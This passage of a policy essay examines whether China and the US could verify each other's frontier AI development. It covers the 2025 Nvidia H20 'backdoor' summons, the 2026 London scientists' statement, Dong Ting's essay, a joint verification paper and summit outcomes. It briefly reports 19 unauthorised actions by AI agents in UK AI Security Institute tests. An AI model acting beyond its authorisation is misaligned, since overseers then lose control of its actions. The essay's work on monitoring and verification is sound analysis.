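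CAICT already runs a set of voluntary commitments under which Chinese companies promise, among other things, to maintain safety teams and test their models. Seventeen companies signed in December 2024, and five more had joined by July 2025. CAICT has published brief summaries of 43 common practices for meeting the commitments, but Concordia AI found them fairly generic, with little detail on what any one company does. An outsider could not use them to check whether a company was keeping its promises. Independent verification would go well beyond this, and Wei's and Hu's signatures do not commit CAICT to attempting it.

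As in Beijing the year before, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. The World AI Conference, which opened in Shanghai the day after the meeting ended, better shows what officials were willing to say publicly. It released a Global AI Governance Action Plan that proposes shared safety-testing platforms, mutual recognition of test results between countries, and a global framework for sharing threat information. Concordia AI noted that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that nobody had identified which agencies would implement it.

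The plan overlaps with the scientists' requests on testing, but none of its safety provisions, as Concordia AI summarises them, concerns compute or the inspection of data centres. At the same conference, an official from the state planning commission confirmed Fu Ying's claim that the safety association CnAISDA had government support. According to Concordia AI, no official had publicly confirmed this before. Beijing was evidently willing to support AI safety work publicly, but it had said much less about letting foreigners check AI development in China.

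### The summons over the H20

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export restrictions, as Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) explains. The Trump administration had banned its sale to China, then reversed the ban in July. Chen notes in *For Nvidia* that the summons came two weeks after the reversal and days after US-China trade talks in Stockholm.

On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, called in Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" (hidden ways for an outsider to gain access) in its H20 chip. Xinhua (2025) reported that the regulator also asked for supporting evidence and said it was acting to protect Chinese users' data. The CAC cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, according to TRT World.

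The regulator based its case on statements by Americans. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the CAC pointed to US lawmakers who wanted exported chips to have "tracking and location" features, and to unnamed American experts who had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was "already mature". Caixin reported that the CAC had said the H20 contains such functions, but neither the Geopolitechs translation nor the one in heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* supports this. The CAC referred to serious security problems in Nvidia's chips but did not describe any flaw found in an H20.

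In May, US Representative Bill Foster had proposed a bill requiring Nvidia to embed tracking functions in its chips to prevent smuggling to China, according to Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025). heise online describes a bill from the same month as bipartisan. Trivium China also mentions Donald Trump's AI Action Plan, released the week before the summons, as background.

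Nvidia first responded by flatly denying that its chips contain backdoors for remote access or control, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025). It gave a fuller answer in early August in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies Reber as a former US government cybersecurity official.

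In NVIDIA's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who learned to operate it could disable the chip. He compares buying a chip with a hardwired switch to buying a car when the dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. His main precedent is the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and its existence undermined users' confidence. Reber does not object to software for diagnostics or performance monitoring if customers know about it and consent.

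Reber was arguing with Washington as well as Beijing, since a tracking requirement could drive away Nvidia's Chinese customers. His assurances could not settle the CAC's question, because a buyer cannot fully inspect a finished chip. The regulator would still have to take Nvidia's word, at least in part, which is the problem verification is supposed to solve.

### Imposed functions and jointly designed ones

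The dispute concerned functions that one country might impose on chips it sells to its rival. Under a law like Foster's, Congress would require the chips to report their location, and an American company would build the function. China would have no say in the design and would learn nothing about American chips in return. The summons is good evidence that Beijing objects to this arrangement, and much stronger evidence of the government's position than any scientist's signature, because it is an official act under Chinese law. Trade bargaining may well have influenced the timing, but Beijing would find it awkward to accept such functions later after publicly calling them a security risk.

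The summons shows how much official policy can differ from scientific discussion. Less than three months earlier, Xue and Zhang had helped produce a research agenda that lists hardware tracking, and even blocking computing jobs, as subjects worth studying. The regulator treated similar functions as a threat once American lawmakers wanted to put tracking into chips bound for China.

Both Chinese and American chips would carry a jointly designed mechanism. Chinese engineers would help design and test it, and a treaty would specify what it reports and to whom. This is much closer to what the scientists had in mind at Venice than tracking on American exports. The CAC's complaint was about those exports, so the summons is not direct evidence of whether Beijing would accept or refuse a joint mechanism.

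The indirect evidence is mildly discouraging. Some of the regulator's concerns would also apply to a joint mechanism, because it would still give foreigners information about computers in China. Remote shutdown would probably be harder to accept, since a rival that gained control of it could disable Chinese data centres in a crisis. Negotiators could leave it out, because a treaty that requires states to declare large training runs needs reports of what the chips have done but not the ability to shut them down.

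Joint design would not remove suspicion of the manufacturer either. If Nvidia built the agreed mechanism into its chips, China would want proof that Nvidia had added nothing else, and Washington would want the same proof about Huawei's chips. Reber's principles also allow monitoring only as optional software under the customer's control, and inspectors could hardly rely on a mechanism that the data centre's owner could switch off. Off-chip monitoring would avoid much of the dispute over manufacturers, though it would still reveal something to a foreign government about what Chinese data centres were doing.

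## 2026: the London statement and a joint paper on US-China verification

The scientists next met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, almost nine months after Beijing summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip. Their statement is about attacks that terrorists, criminals and lone individuals might carry out with AI, and it does not mention chips. Chinese scholars wrote more directly about verification later that year, in an August essay from Tsinghua and a November paper with Western co-authors.

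### The London statement

Yao and Zhang both signed the statement in London, according to Tsinghua IIIS. Tsinghua AIR published the text in English and Chinese. The signatories predict that non-state actors with "minimal capacity" will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They expect biological misuse to follow, and think the US and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate.

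Most of the proposals concern what each country should do at home. The leading AI countries would build the capacity to test frontier models for cyberattack skills and the ability to help with biological misuse. Governments and developers would jointly set thresholds of cyber capability, and any model that reached one would have to be tested before deployment. Its release might also be delayed so that defenders could fix vulnerabilities first. For biology, the signatories suggest tiers of oversight like those for laboratories that handle pathogens, with authorities getting early access to potentially dangerous models.

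The signatories want the cyber thresholds written into a "legal compact" because they don't think voluntary commitments are enough. This is firmer than the voluntary promises Chinese companies had made through CAICT. But the signatories do not say whether states would be parties to the compact or who would check that developers complied. Their proposals for cooperation between countries are mainly to share information about AI-enabled cyber threats and coordinate the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

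The official Chinese translation uses 自主评测能力 for "domestic capacity to evaluate". 自主 (zìzhǔ) means "independent" or "self-directed", and Chinese officials often use it when discussing technological self-reliance. A Chinese reader could easily take the clause to mean that China should be able to test models without foreign help, which is very different from letting foreigners test Chinese models.

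The word "verification" is used only for confirming users' identities and in "formal verification", which means mathematically proving that code behaves as intended. No clause covers compute or one state checking another.

This is not a retreat from Venice, because terrorist groups don't sign treaties or declare training runs. An attacker who uses somebody else's model also needs little compute, so counting the chips in large data centres would not reveal the attack. Both governments want to keep such tools away from criminals, so each has less reason to suspect the other of cheating.

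The signatories propose no way to check whether developers ran the agreed tests. This omission matters more for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once people have downloaded them. The signatories consider delayed release particularly important for these models. If a Chinese company skipped the tests and published a dangerous model, the model could harm American hospitals, and Chinese hospitals face the same risk from American companies. Each government therefore has an interest in knowing whether the other country's developers ran the tests.

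### Dong Ting's case for verification before trust

Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), addresses a similar problem in the August essay. It opens with 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents that Britain's AI Security Institute had reported from its tests, but soon turns to criticising American practice. Dong argues that because US institutions write most of the standards for dangerous models and US companies build the models, access depends more on geopolitical camps than on safety records. Dong thinks that terms such as "safety case" have become tools of industrial policy that protect certain companies and make export controls look respectable. Several of Dong's Tsinghua colleagues, including Fu Ying, had asked developers for safety cases at Venice, so the term is more contentious in China than their signatures might suggest.

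Dong still wants outside checks. Beijing distrusts an evaluation system built around closed American models, and a safety pledge that no outsider can verify does little to reassure Washington. Dong disagrees with the usual advice to rebuild trust first and cooperate afterwards, because Cold War arms control used seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections so that neither side had to rely on the other's good intentions.

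For AI, Dong proposes that third parties test a model's most worrying abilities before release, including writing attack code and deceiving people. Others should be able to repeat the tests to check disputed results. After release, the system would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. One common method puts a fingerprint of the previous entry in each new one, so that changing an old entry creates a detectable mismatch. Dong adds that mathematical proof can sometimes settle whether code written by a model does what it should, and that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data.

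According to the essay, the tests and tools are at an early stage, and governments will still argue about where to draw red lines and where the test data comes from. Dong also thinks arms control inspections offer only limited guidance because AI models are opaque and change quickly, so verification would have to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed".

The comparison with the Cold War is incomplete because Dong does not mention chips or compute. Seismic stations could detect undeclared nuclear tests, but Dong's methods all start from a model submitted for testing or a system that already keeps records, so none of them would reveal a state's hidden training run. Dong does go further than the London signatories on the politics, writing that even strategic rivals will need to agree on how to test and monitor the most capable systems.

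### The November paper

On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper entirely about verification between the two countries. Four of its twelve authors are Chinese scholars: Song Yuxin, Lu Chuanying, Zhang Xueyu and Wang Dong. Saad Siddiqui helped to write both this paper and Bucknall and colleagues' 2025 paper, which had no Chinese scholars among its authors.

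Shih and colleagues make the modest claim that verification can give a country more confidence that others are keeping shared safety commitments, which could widen the range of cross-border risks on which China and the US can cooperate. As in arms control, a government that cannot tell whether its rival is complying has to plan for the possibility that it isn't, and will probably agree only to measures it could safely keep alone.

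The paper draws lessons from past cooperation, including its limits. These precedents may help less than hoped, because Dong's examples and several of Bucknall and colleagues' come from the Cold War and mostly concern the US and the Soviet Union. China was not a party to the Open Skies Treaty, for instance. Such cases show that bitter rivals can verify an agreement, but they are poor evidence of what China would let inspectors see.

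Shih and colleagues then examine how to turn a goal for AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check. Chinese leaders often say that AI must always remain under human control, but no inspector could verify that as it stands. The Beijing red line against AI improving itself without human approval is a little closer to a checkable claim. An invented example of a checkable version is "No training run above a certain size started at this company last month without the approval of a named person."

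The paper discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches to verifying such claims, and describes the three as complementary. Its abstract does not define these terms, but the invented claim about approvals suggests how methods of each kind might work together.

**Oversight.** Auditors could read the approvals and interview the people who gave them, and an employee who knew of an unapproved run could report it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the EU, the US and China all have laws or initiatives under which oversight bodies audit AI safety. It also lists whistleblower protection as a way to verify developers' claims. But a Chinese auditor's report might not convince the US government, and the Chinese government might regard an American auditor as a spy.

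The company could use cryptography to prove that its records contain an approval for every large run, without handing over the records. An article on Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, suggests that China and the US could use such methods to verify compliance with an AI treaty. The proof would cover only the runs the company had recorded.

Evidence from the computing infrastructure could fill that gap. If power meters showed three weeks of heavy, steady use but the company's records listed no large run for that period, inspectors would know to ask about the mismatch. They would still need the records, because meters can't show who approved a run.

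"Infrastructure" could mean off-chip monitoring, functions inside the chips, or both, and the difference matters a good deal for China. After the H20 episode, Chinese officials would probably find devices around the chips easier to accept, particularly if Chinese engineers had helped to build them. The abstract mentions neither chips nor compute, so the label "infrastructure-based" does not by itself show that the four Chinese authors support chip mechanisms.

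Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, as well as engagement with "relevant public authorities and industry practitioners". They want to support dialogue and prepare for more capable AI systems, which may call for more ambitious measures, but they are not asking Beijing to admit inspectors now.

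These reservations probably made it easier for scholars in China to put their names to the paper. They are also reasonable, given how little of the technology anyone has tested against a determined state. The paper still goes beyond the 2024 Venice statement in one respect. That statement was mainly about other things and mentioned checks between states as something research might one day make possible. Shih and colleagues write entirely about such checks, name the United States and China, and consider how to carry out the research so that both countries would trust the results.

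### Who the Chinese authors are

Wang Dong is a professor at Peking University and executive director of its Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding. In January 2026 he spoke in Beijing at the launch of a research project called "Building Global Consensus on AI Guardrails", as Zhang Yunbi reported for China Daily in *Global research project on AI guardrails launched in Beijing* (2026). The project aims to compare existing guardrails and propose ways to build a global consensus and put it into practice. Wang said countries still differed markedly in how they assess risks and where they set boundaries for AI.

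Zhang Xueyu was a research assistant at Wang's institute in August 2025, when the two published *全球人工智能治理的中国愿景* (2025), an article on China's vision for global AI governance. They praise the approach that China set out at that year's World AI Conference, which they say favours consultation over technological confrontation and common security over unilateral monopoly. Neither is a dissident, and like the scientists who sign IDAIS statements, they have presumably considered how their work will be received in Beijing.

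Lu Chuanying contributed a chapter on Chinese and American routes to artificial general intelligence to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). The Chinese edition describes the contributors, including Dong, as members of the centre's AI project. CISS has held 14 track-two meetings on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019.

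None of the four signed any of the first four IDAIS statements. (Lu Chaochao, who signed at Venice and Shanghai, is a different person.) The paper and the dialogues are not fully independent, because the Safe AI Forum is behind both, but the paper includes Chinese scholars of international relations who had not signed those statements.

### Is there a Chinese verification community?

A group of Western specialists had recently doubted that there was anyone in China to work with. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by Naci Cankaya, describes a two-day workshop in Berkeley, California, where about 40 people discussed how to verify future treaties on AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, initiated the workshop. The participants largely agreed on a first version of the technology, in which one side would declare what its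 data centre had been doing and the other would check this with off-chip devices and a secure cluster of machines.

The workshop also discussed when and how to include Chinese researchers. According to Cankaya, the participants found the AI safety community in mainland China "nascent, but emerging" and a treaty-oriented verification community "essentially nonexistent". The post is undated but was online by 24 August 2026, so the participants could not have known about the November paper.

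Even without that paper, the judgement looks a little harsh. Chinese scientists had signed a passage in 2024 on verifying declared training runs, and two Tsinghua scholars had helped plan a research agenda that covers hardware tracking. But none of them had made treaty verification their main work, and Cankaya acknowledges that parts of the assessment are a view "from the outside".

The November paper makes the claim harder to defend for policy scholars, though it may well still be right for engineers. Wang, Zhang and Lu work on international relations and security, and Dong's essay is about policy. The Berkeley group wanted people who could design network hardware and then try to break it, and none of these texts shows that anyone in mainland China is doing this for a treaty. If China has no such engineers by the time negotiations start, its diplomats may have to either accept American equipment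 or go without any.

### What Beijing has accepted

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. The two governments had last held official talks on AI in May 2024, as Xiao (2026), a deputy director of CISS, points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

Xi addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. In the translation quoted by MIRI, he warned that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for technological monitoring and early warning systems. His concerns were close to the scientists', but he did not propose that countries monitor one another.

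The conference's official text does not propose it either. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) has fifteen points, several of them on risk. It says that leading companies should develop AI "with prudence" and put guardrails on their models, and that AI agents should have mechanisms for tracing their behaviour. It also calls for global emergency mechanisms against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, as the London signatories might have wanted. Beijing Review's copy of the same text, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), is dated 17 July, the opening day, so the organisers had evidently settled the wording before most of the discussions.

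The point closest to verification is about helping countries recognise one another's standards. This could reduce checking between states, since a country that recognises another's standards may accept its certificates without repeating the tests. An agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai was also signed at the conference. The organization's stated aims centre on helping developing countries with AI, and its principles include respect for national sovereignty.

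The September talks with Washington produced more concrete results. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The two sides agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Xi's state visit followed a few days later. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November.

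According to the ChinaTechNews report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American version is nearly identical but uses the term "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

An incident channel is useful but doesn't let either government verify what the other says, because the one receiving a message has only the sender's word for it. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a case where this could matter, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and one government has minutes to decide whether the other has attacked. If Beijing called to say that the system had acted on its own, Washington would want evidence. Tamper-evident records of the kind Dong describes might provide some, if the two sides had agreed beforehand on how to keep and read them. An incident channel could therefore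 give both governments a practical reason to take up verification, though neither account of the September agreement mentions it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and were both strongly interested in it, but had not discussed how to define it. The US had tightened its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

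None of these official texts accepts verification between states. MIRI's memo, which covers the period up to July, also contains no official offer to let other countries check Chinese AI development. MIRI wrote the memo to collect encouraging statements from China, so it would surely have included such an offer had there been one.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, has since recommended that the government use its official dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.
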